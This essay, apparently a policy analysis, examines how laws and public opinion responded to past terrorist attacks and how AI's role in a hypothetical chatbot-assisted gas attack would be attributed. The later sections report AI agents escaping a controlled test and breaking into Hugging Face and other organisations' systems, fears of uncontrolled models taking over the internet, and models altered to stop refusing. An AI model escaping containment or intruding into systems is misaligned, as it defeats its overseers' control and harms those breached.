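In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. The supplier sent them, but its staff grew suspicious and alerted the authorities, who recovered the vials unopened. Prosecutors then found that a private citizen could legally own plague bacteria, so they charged Harris with fraud for misrepresenting himself in the order. He received probation.

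Less than a year later, Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and regulate their transfer between laboratories. Harris's parcel had a high signal value for an event without victims because anyone could understand what it revealed about the law. The timing also helped, since Congress was already working on a large antiterrorism bill in response to the Oklahoma City bombing, and the pathogen controls became one section of it. Without that bill, the Harris case might have led to little more than a hearing.

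The new rules covered laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens, but not laboratories that only kept them. Salmonella was not on the list, so the rules would not have stopped the Oregon poisonings either.

### Tokyo

Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on several Tokyo subway trains on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people, by Peter Bergen's count in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, and thousands more sought treatment. The cult had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bergen takes the low death toll as a sign that such weapons were hard to make at the time.

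Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until April 1995, when its parliament, the Diet, outlawed the production, possession and release of sarin and similar substances. That month the Diet also passed the law Japan needed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the government had signed two years earlier. In December it gave the authorities more power to supervise religious organisations. An attempt to dissolve Aum under an old law against subversion failed in 1997, and in 1999 the Diet created a system for monitoring groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder.

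Aum had used sarin before, in a June 1994 attack that killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto. An eighth died years later. The police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured, and no ban followed. The Tokyo attack, nine months later, also used sarin, but it was larger and struck the capital. The attacks also differed in attribution, because after Matsumoto nobody could yet say that an organised group was making nerve gas.

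### The anthrax letters

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001 and made 17 others ill. They arrived just after the September 11 attacks, and some went to senators. The response was very large for a toll of five:

- In October 2001, the Patriot Act made it a crime to possess dangerous biological agents without a peaceful purpose, and barred some categories of people from handling listed ones.
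- In June 2002, a bioterrorism law required laboratories that held listed pathogens to register, and required background checks on people with access to them.
- In July 2004, the Project BioShield Act set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments.

The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, raised its spending on biodefence from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003.

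According to Bergen, the letters also convinced President Bush that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States, and this fear contributed to the invasion of Iraq. But the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an American government laboratory. A 2011 scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. The first laws were mostly designed to keep pathogens from outsiders, but if the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with authorised access. In 2010, nine years after the letters, the government ordered closer vetting of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

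### Fertiliser on two continents

Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995. Its main explosive ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. The antiterrorism law of April 1996 did not control sales of the fertiliser. Congress ordered such controls in December 2007, more than twelve years after the bombing.

The task went to the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is now responsible for it. The department asked for comments in October 2008 and published a proposal in August 2011. According to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, every buyer and seller would have to register, the government would check their names against its terrorist watchlist, and businesses would keep records of each sale for two years. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed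 15 people, but the proposal made no progress. A technical report followed in 2019. The Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed the rule that September, under "Long-Term Actions".

The European Union also moved slowly, but it did complete its rules. Bombers using homemade explosives killed 52 people in London in July 2005, and several other plots in Europe used similar materials. In January 2013 the EU adopted a regulation that stopped members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, unless their country issued licences. It also required sellers to report suspicious purchases. After the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, the EU replaced the regulation with a stricter one, which took effect in 2021.

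The scope of the rules is a likelier explanation than greater European concern about bombs. The EU's restrictions applied to the general public and left farmers and industrial users largely alone, whereas the American proposal would have covered every farmer who bought the fertiliser. Repeated attacks also helped, since each gave European officials another occasion to return to the subject.

### Chemical plants

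The United States regulated chemical plants even though no terrorist had caused a disaster at one. After September 11, officials worried that attackers might use a plant's chemicals to harm people nearby, and in 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began a programme of security standards and inspections. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, states that by 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of roughly 45,000 and was continuously checking some 500,000 people for links to terrorism. The checks had begun only in 2015 and cost about $500,000 a year.

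The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. Shortly before, the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but a motion to consider the bill failed in the Senate. Florida Politics' *Laurel Lee continues leadership on anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities* (2024) names Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle. He objected that nobody had properly reviewed the programme's cost and effectiveness.

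Plant owners now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA offers voluntary help, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended that CISA at least offer voluntary checks against the watchlist, and CISA did not agree. CISA had not formally assessed how ending the programme affected security, so Paul's complaint about missing evidence applies to the decision to end the programme as well as to its operation.

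| Event | Toll | Main legal response | Time taken | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | 751 ill | No new controls on pathogens | None | Another case led to controls in 1996 |
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | 13 killed | Ban on sarin and similar substances | About 1 month | Monitoring of the cult from 1999 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 killed | Antiterrorism law, 1996; order to regulate fertiliser, 2007 | 1 year; 12.7 years | Fertiliser rule unfinished in September 2025 |
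| Harris's order, 1995 | None | Controls on transfers of pathogens | Under 1 year | Extended to possession in 2001 and 2002 |
| September 11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 killed | Chemical plant standards, among many others | About 6 years | Plant standards expired in July 2023 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 killed | Laws of 2001, 2002 and 2004 | Weeks to 3 years | Closer vetting of insiders from 2010 |
| London bombings, 2005 | 52 killed | EU controls on explosives precursors | 7.5 years | Stricter regulation in 2019 |

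### Whether laws follow the last attack's method

Legislators often seem to ban whatever the last attacker used. Japan banned sarin, and the United States restricted plague bacteria after the Harris case and spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters. Public spending followed a similar pattern. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that American federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Including grants to fire departments, most of them intended for terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55. The government's attention had shifted to terrorism even though the risk of floods had not fallen.

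Oklahoma City is the clearest exception. The bombing was the deadliest terrorist attack on American soil before September 11, and it was widely known that the bomber had used fertiliser, yet the fertiliser is the only material in this account that the United States has not managed to regulate. The chemical plant standards are a different kind of exception, because they dealt with a method that terrorists had not used. Legislators also sometimes looked beyond the weapon. Japan acted against the organisation, and the American law of 2002 also covered food and drinking water.

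The laws therefore seem to depend less on the method of attack than on who else uses the material. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for sarin or plague, so a ban disrupts little and has few opponents, whereas farmers need fertiliser. Seven cases can't establish this, especially since people remember them because of what followed, but it explains the legal response to the Oklahoma City bombing better than a rule based on the method of the last attack.

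After the station attack, legislators could regulate the gas or the chatbot. Chemical controls could build on existing laws and would inconvenience relatively few people. Restrictions on downloadable AI models would affect very many harmless users, which makes them more like controls on fertiliser than controls on sarin.

### Who is in power

A shock can also move the law in the opposite direction to what reformers expect. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin tested this in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They collected gun bills and laws from all 50 American states over 25 years, and compared states after a mass shooting with states that had none over the same period. Nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen, so the difference is a fair estimate of a shooting's effect on gun policy.

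A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state where it happened by 15 per cent over the following year. Per death, its effect on bills was about 66 times that of an ordinary gun homicide. So far, this supports the idea that a concentrated shock gets legislators' attention.

In the year after a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures doubled the number of laws they passed to loosen gun restrictions. The researchers found no significant change under Democratic control, and no significant rise in laws that tightened restrictions. A legislator who thinks armed citizens deter killers will see a massacre as a reason to let more people carry guns, just as an AI company might see an attack as a reason to build better defensive AI.

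The wishes of voters near the shootings do not fully explain these laws. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. Comparing successful shootings with failed ones gave similar results. But one county seldom decides who controls a state legislature. Local officials can also resist a law after it passes. The UCLA Anderson Review, citing the news organisation The Trace, reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

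Conservative governing parties have sometimes tightened gun laws after mass shootings. In March 2018, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. Australia's conservative government secured an agreement to ban most semi-automatic rifles 12 days after a man killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Poliquin himself expected better-organised gun-control campaigners to have more influence after future shootings than their predecessors had. These two exceptions deserve less weight than an average over 25 years, but they show that a governing party can change its position.

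The laws on pathogens are stronger evidence against a general rule. The Senate passed the bioterrorism law of 2002 by 98 votes to 0, and BioShield by 99 to 0. Gun control had divided the parties long before the shootings, but neither party had an established position on anthrax. The gun study is therefore a good guide to AI only if the parties take firm and opposing positions on AI before an attack. If they haven't, the response to the first attack might be closer to the unanimous votes on pathogens.

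Public opinion shifts in a fairly consistent direction after terrorism, but not very far. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* combined 1,733 estimates from 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. The average correlation with exposure to terrorism, or with fear or anger about it, was 0.126 for hostility to other groups, 0.131 for conservative attitudes and 0.090 for rallying around the nation and its leaders. A correlation of 0.131 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 100 of how warmly people feel towards a party or group, it would correspond to a move from 50 to about 57.

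Even these averages probably overstate the effect of a typical attack. Studies that measured exposure to particular acts of violence, rather than how threatened people felt, found a correlation of only 0.072 with conservative attitudes. The rally effect was 0.224 in studies of September 11 and 0.061 in the others. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, likewise concluded that much of the European evidence for rallying came from unusual cases such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A government that expects the public to rally behind it after an attack is probably generalising from the most famous attacks.

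The studies that Godefroidt combined mainly measured attitudes to groups, leaders and security, so they cannot show whether attacks turn people against the tools used. Hostility was strongest, at 0.153, towards groups that people closely associated with the attackers. Support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties also rose, with a correlation of 0.164. These results suggest that after the station attack, a politician might find it easier to win support for watching the attackers' community than for regulating chatbots. But only 2 per cent of the estimates concerned far-right terrorism, and very few came from outside the West, so the pattern could differ for other attackers and countries.

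### How long attention has to last

Monthly surveys in Britain suggest how long legislators have before public concern fades. In the days after three deadly attacks between 2005 and 2013, the proportion of people who thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about 52 per cent to more than 75 per cent. It stayed high for at least four months after the London bombings, but was back to normal or nearly so a month after the two smaller attacks. Japan's ban on sarin came within that period, but the American antiterrorism law took a year and the EU's chemical controls took more than seven.

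Healy and Malhotra offer a reason why politicians might leave reforms unfinished once attention has moved on. They compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their model accounts for each county's usual voting habits and for national swings, and estimates how many votes the president's party gains from spending on relief (after a disaster) and on preparedness (to limit the next one).

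Relief won votes. The expected gain is 0.454 multiplied by the change in the natural logarithm of relief per person plus one. If relief rises from $1 to $10 a person, the gain is

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it was a much better investment than relief. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated that it saved about $15 when they included later cycles, after allowing for interest and for wear on things like flood defences. The statistical uncertainty runs from roughly $3 to $27, but even the low end is a good return. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

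Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, so simple short-sightedness does not seem to explain the votes. They responded to relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not to relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. By the same logic, a government would gain more votes from compensating the families of the sixty people who died in the station than from making chemical suppliers check their customers.

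The record after 2001 suggests that this does not carry over from floods and storms to terrorism. Congress voted billions of dollars for vaccines against outbreaks that had not happened, and presumably thought voters would approve, or at least would blame it for doing nothing if a second attack came.

Repeated attacks do not seem to weaken the initial reaction either. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2026), in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, looked for a decline in more than 800 estimates from some 170 studies. Reported effects had shrunk since 2001, but mainly because so many early studies dealt with September 11 and the United States. The trend disappeared once they allowed for such differences. They also compared two attacks near London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, and found that both shifted attitudes by similar amounts within days. This casts some doubt on the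 view that a tenth AI-assisted attack would leave people unmoved. However, Islamist attacks in the West are still rare, and nobody measured what respondents thought about the technology the attackers used.

Fading attention also affects laws in different ways. The fertiliser rule needed officials to keep working on it after the public had lost interest, and it stalled. The chemical plant programme needed Congress to renew it, so one determined senator was able to help end it even though almost the entire House supported it. The controls on pathogens have no expiry date, so fading attention protected them. Anyone who wanted to repeal them would have had to get Congress interested in the subject again.

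Legislators who wanted AI rules to outlast the alarm over the station attack would therefore do well to leave out an expiry date. But a law written within a month, about models that developers replace several times a year, could soon target the wrong thing, and it would be just as hard to repeal.

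## Whether AI would be blamed for an attack

Legislators would be more likely to regulate chatbots after the station attack if they thought a chatbot had made it possible. They might not think so, because everybody could agree that sixty deaths were a catastrophe and still call it a terrorist or chemical catastrophe, or a failure by the police.

Attribution is one of MIRI's eight tests for a warning shot, but it combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the attackers used AI, whether it made a difference, and whether the public believes it did. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. According to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, police described this as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Nobody disputes that he used ChatGPT, but he might well have built the same device without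 it. He was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, and OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public.

### The chance that AI made the difference

For most attacks, nobody can know what would have happened without AI, but a simple formula shows which attacks are easier to judge. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a plot succeeds without AI and *p*₁ the chance that it succeeds with AI, and assume that AI never spoils a plot that would otherwise have worked. If an attack succeeds with AI, the chance that it would have failed without AI is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁. The figures below are invented.

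| Attack | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Chance that AI made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bombing or stabbing | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Attack for which AI doubles the chance of success | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Poison gas made by three untrained people | 1% | 20% | 95% |

The top row matches the imaginary country in which AI raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 13 a year. Over ten years, AI would be responsible for 30 of the 130 successful attacks. But a lawyer who had to show that a particular attack would probably not have succeeded without AI would lose all 130 cases, because the chance of that is only 23 per cent in each case.

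AI's contribution is much clearer when amateurs do something that amateurs normally can't. The station attack would therefore be unusually easy to attribute to AI, provided investigators find out about the chatbot.

### What investigators can find

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer may have a record of who asked for what. Anthropic detected a hacking campaign this way in September 2025, when it noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and it disclosed the campaign that November. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The victims did not have to work out that AI was involved, because Anthropic announced it. However, outsiders had to rely on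 Anthropic's account, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for them to check.

In the breaches of nine Mexican government agencies, the evidence of AI use came from outside the AI company. The Israeli firm Gambit Security found records of the attacker's exchanges with Claude, and the speed of the code changes also pointed to an AI agent. Sometimes it takes two organisations to establish what happened. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's disclosure connected them with OpenAI's internal tests.

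Developers' records are imperfect evidence of AI's role in an attack. A company may keep old conversations only if its systems flagged them as dangerous, and systems that failed to recognise a danger in time to stop it may not have flagged the conversation either. The company might also prefer to stay silent. Some uses of AI look innocent even to someone reading the whole conversation. For example, the former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed had used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, among other things.

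Those interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, but Boko Haram had been using AI since 2023. For two years or more, people in north-east Nigeria could have suffered an AI-assisted attack without anyone outside the group knowing that AI was involved. Researchers reported the group's use of AI long after the attacks, too late to affect how people first understood them.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer gets no record of its use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that people can use and modify such a model without oversight, and that its developer cannot recall it. Altered versions become hard to trace as they spread, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers still need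 to develop tools for tracing the origin of harmful models.

The police know about the chatbot in the station attack only because the attackers kept their laptop. If they had thrown it into a river, investigators would have had to work out how three people with no training had made poison gas. They would have considered help from AI as one theory and help from a chemist still at large as another.

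Accounts of what AI did can differ even when prosecutors have written it down. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Stephen Casper mentions the "Red Four attack in India", in which he says people consulted AI models about making harmful compounds such as ricin. The name is almost certainly a mishearing of Red Fort, the Delhi monument near the site of the November 2025 bombing, which killed more than a dozen people. But the charge sheet in that case reportedly concerns advice on an explosive device, not a poison. Police in Gujarat announced a separate ricin plot that same month, so the remark may combine two cases. If specialists can disagree about this a year later, the public is unlikely to have a clear idea of what the chatbot contributed.

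AI's role in a pandemic would be even harder to establish, because investigators would have to show that somebody had made the pathogen and released it, and then that AI had helped. But if a pandemic were engineered, the public might make up its mind about AI long before scientists did, or even if they never did. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, yet an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023 found that about two-thirds of Americans thought it had definitely or probably come from a Chinese laboratory.

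### The Belfer Center's forecast

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026, does this for an attack that has not yet taken place. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute, describes two scenarios, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

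Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Developers of closed models control all access to them, and Casper thinks they can make these models very secure against consistent misuse if they use all the available protections, including monitoring users. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer options. He also says that open models have reliably stayed only about six months behind the best closed ones.

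If he is right, the first major attack will probably be hard to attribute. The companies that monitor their users most carefully would have the best evidence, but they are the least likely to have supplied the model. A developer that neglected safeguards may also have kept poor records.

The forecast also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. Casper says that Hugging Face offers some 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. If attackers used one of these, critics could blame the company that trained the original, the person who altered it, the platform that distributed it or the government that allowed all this, and each could plausibly blame another. If the attackers used a hosted chatbot instead, there would be one obvious company to call to a hearing.

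The pre-mortem is partly meant for that argument. Casper says the team hoped to help prevent an attack or, failing that, to speed up a better-informed discussion afterwards so that it does not happen again. An inquiry could start from the decisions the paper identifies and examine which of them mattered. Having the team's predictions from before the attack would help, because people who explain a disaster only afterwards can make almost any theory fit. Casper describes governments' task as making such events rarer and easier to endure, and he does not promise that they can prevent every attack.

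However, the nine predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. Breaking Defense argues that terrorists are more likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people every year. A bombing that killed sixty people would pass the team's casualty threshold but fall outside its predictions, and AI's part in it would be especially easy to overlook.

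### Whom people blame

Terrorists were using published instructions long before chatbots existed. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from their army training, weapons manuals and a white supremacist novel, while the Boston Marathon bombers followed an article in an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City attack killed 168 people and the Boston attack killed 5, a difference Breaking Defense attributes largely to better knowledge, planning and logistics. Yet most people would hold the bombers responsible for both attacks, and few would think of the novel or the magazine at all. If a chatbot helped someone carry out an attack, the public could likewise blame the attacker and overlook the chatbot.

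Unlike a novel, a chatbot can answer questions. The company hosting it can also see a customer's messages and call the police, whereas a publisher does not know who is reading its novel. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian officials were angry that OpenAI had not called the police. Public anger may therefore depend less on how much the AI helped than on how much the company knew. Developers of downloadable models would then again avoid blame, because they know nothing about any particular user.

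When a state is behind a cyberattack, it tends to get most of the blame. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 relied on a technique that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Microsoft's president criticised governments for stockpiling such techniques, but the United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea, and most accounts name North Korea as the culprit. If a foreign government used an American model to shut down a power grid, American politicians would have even more reason to talk about that government.

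Surveys give a rough idea of how people divide responsibility when no enemy is involved. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans short stories about harm involving AI and asked them to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). Before they had read anything else, participants gave the user an average rank of about 1.8, the developer or deployer 2.0, and the system 2.2. Random answers would have averaged 2.0 for each, so people blamed the user most, but only slightly.

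Most of the stories were about mistakes, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. One described a deliberate misinformation campaign, but none described an attack. Someone who set out to kill commuters would surely rank well ahead of everyone else for blame. The method did not allow ties, so it cannot show whether people consider the developer almost as guilty as the user or hardly guilty at all.

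The more useful result concerns what changes people's minds. Hou and colleagues had 97 of the participants read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards these people took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. They did not noticeably change how much they blamed users or developers. For users, the data were nearly five times as likely if the articles had no effect on blame as if they had one. For developers, the figure was about three. (The result for the AI system itself was inconclusive.)

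Fearing AI and blaming it therefore seem to be partly separate. After the station attack, someone could hold the three attackers wholly responsible and still want stricter rules for chatbots, because the attack had shown what chatbots could do. This supports the expectation that an attack would change policy, since the public may not need to blame AI for that to happen. But people's reactions to a few articles read in one sitting are weak evidence of how they would react to living through an attack.

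The other participants read neutral descriptions of AI, some presenting it as an agent that thinks and creates and others as a tool that people use. The wording made no meaningful difference to whom readers blamed. The headline "Chatbot helped terrorists" might therefore affect opinion no more than "Terrorists used chatbot", at least on first reading.

Some disputes about blame come from confusing fault with cause. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that alarming reports about AI agents are usually followed by "debunkings" that blame bad programming or careless security. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, blames human error and hubris for the July 2026 incident. But Rogoff also says AI can amplify small human mistakes, and the Breakthrough Journal article accepts that software can do terrible damage without acting on its own motives. A commentator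 who insists that people, not AI, carried out an attack may be right about who deserves punishment, but legislators need to know whether the same people could have done it without the AI.

### When the wrong thing gets the blame

A mistaken attribution can change policy as much as a correct one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the basis of false claims that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

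False accounts don't always last that long. When bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. Evidence almost immediately pointed to Islamist extremists, and voters removed the government three days after the attack. Spanish police had suspects and physical evidence within days, but investigators of an outbreak, or of an attack prepared with a downloaded AI model, might have nothing comparable for months.

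In that time, most of the available evidence about AI could come from people with a stake in the answer. A company whose chatbot the attackers had used would have reason to say that the chatbot's answers were harmless or already public. Competitors that sell closed models might stress the danger of open-weight ones. A government could find it convenient to blame a foreign model, and campaigners who had long predicted such an attack might conclude from thin evidence that AI had played a part. Homeland Security Newswire finds today's warnings about AI and bioterrorism more credible than those of 2003 because they come from industry leaders instead of politicians. This is only modestly reassuring, because industry leaders have interests too.

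People could wrongly blame AI for an outbreak or miss its role in an attack. Legislators might restrict AI after a natural outbreak, or pass only chemical controls after an AI-assisted attack because investigators never found the attacker's laptop. The harm would depend on the policy they chose. Rules requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would be useful whether the next attacker relied on a chatbot, a textbook or a university degree. But a government that retaliated against the country that produced the model could not undo the damage if a laboratory found six months later that the outbreak was natural.

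## How the public and governments reacted to AI incidents, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI announced that its own agents had caused the best-known AI incident of 2026, so people knew AI was involved, which they might not know after the station attack. This incident and the other events that have alarmed people since ChatGPT appeared are the closest thing to a test of how a society reacts when it knows AI was involved. The test is imperfect, because none of these events caused mass casualties and the most widely discussed did not involve anyone trying to do harm.

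### From ChatGPT to the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release showed the public in a single day what specialists had watched develop for years, though it was a product launch and not a disaster. In March 2023 Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed an open letter asking for a pause in developing more powerful systems. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that October, and governments held their first summit on the subject in England days later. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

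In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much the model helped find flaws in practice. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

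On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company had known at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Pointer (2026) describes later disclosures, in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, that agents from several large technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies.

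In September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown. According to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of uncontrolled models could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should moderate its pace. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns and put off its plans to sell shares to the public that year.

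The cancellation did not delay OpenAI's releases for long. By 18 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, above Google's latest model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

### What the polls recorded

Measuring whether an event changed public opinion requires asking similar samples the same question before and after it. Several American pollsters have asked a question about AI more than once. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reports whether people think AI will do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac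 repeated that question in a September survey with the same title. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers views on regulation and on AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times covers views on the effect AI is having on society now.

| Poll and answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points | What happened in between |
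|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% (12–18 Dec 2022) | 52% (31 Jul–6 Aug 2023) | +14 | ChatGPT's first months |
| Pew Research Center: same answer | 50% (9–15 Jun 2025) | 52% (22–28 Jun 2026) | +2 | Mythos |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 | Probably not the Hugging Face disclosure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (19–23 Mar 2026) | +11 | None of the 2026 incidents |
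| Quinnipiac University Poll: same answer | 55% (19–23 Mar 2026) | 53% (published 30 Sep 2026) | −2 | Mythos, Hugging Face, later disclosures, the resignation |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact | 41.9% (17 Feb–20 Mar 2026) | 39.5% (16 Jun–19 Jul 2026) | −2.4 | Mythos |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: too little regulation | 65.4% (same dates) | 67.9% (same dates) | +2.5 | Mythos |
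| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos): negative impact | 36% (Aug 2026) | 39% (17–20 Sep 2026) | +3 | The resignation and calls to slow down |

Chance alone can make two polls differ. If their margins of error are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin for the difference between their results is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²), which is larger than either. For two polls with margins of 3 points each, it is about 4.2 points.

By that standard, only ChatGPT's release was closely followed by a large jump. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between a survey taken two weeks after the release and another less than eight months later. It then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent in four surveys over almost three years, while the models improved greatly. This stability would make sense if people were comparing AI with recent AI, as they compare the weather with recent weather,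 or if most of those inclined to worry were already worried.

The jump counts against the view that only a disaster can change people's minds. ChatGPT let people try AI, which had been an abstraction to most of them. However, Pew's surveys were too far apart to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of everything that came with it, including newer models, the open letter and extensive press coverage.

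### Who noticed Mythos?

Governments noticed Mythos in the spring, but the public seems to have paid much less attention. Annenberg ran one survey before Mythos was announced and one after. Because 1,241 people answered both, differences between samples affect the comparison less than usual. The change in the share expecting a negative impact has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −7.2 to +2.4 points, which makes a substantial rise in pessimism unlikely. The share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI did not rise either. It was 78 per cent in the spring and 76 per cent in the summer.

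Among the same people, opposition to building new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). This was the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. Public opinion can therefore move a long way in four months, but it moved over a building people could picture nearby, not over a model most of them could not use. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 72 per cent of those who opposed a local AI data centre cited electricity costs as a reason, 64 per cent cited water and 41 per cent cited noise.

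Using AI did not reduce this opposition. Heavy users were much less likely than people who never used AI to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (29 against 54 per cent), but 60 per cent of heavy users still opposed a local data centre.

### The summer of disclosures

Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Its results are therefore a good baseline for the summer but cannot show how opinion changed during it.

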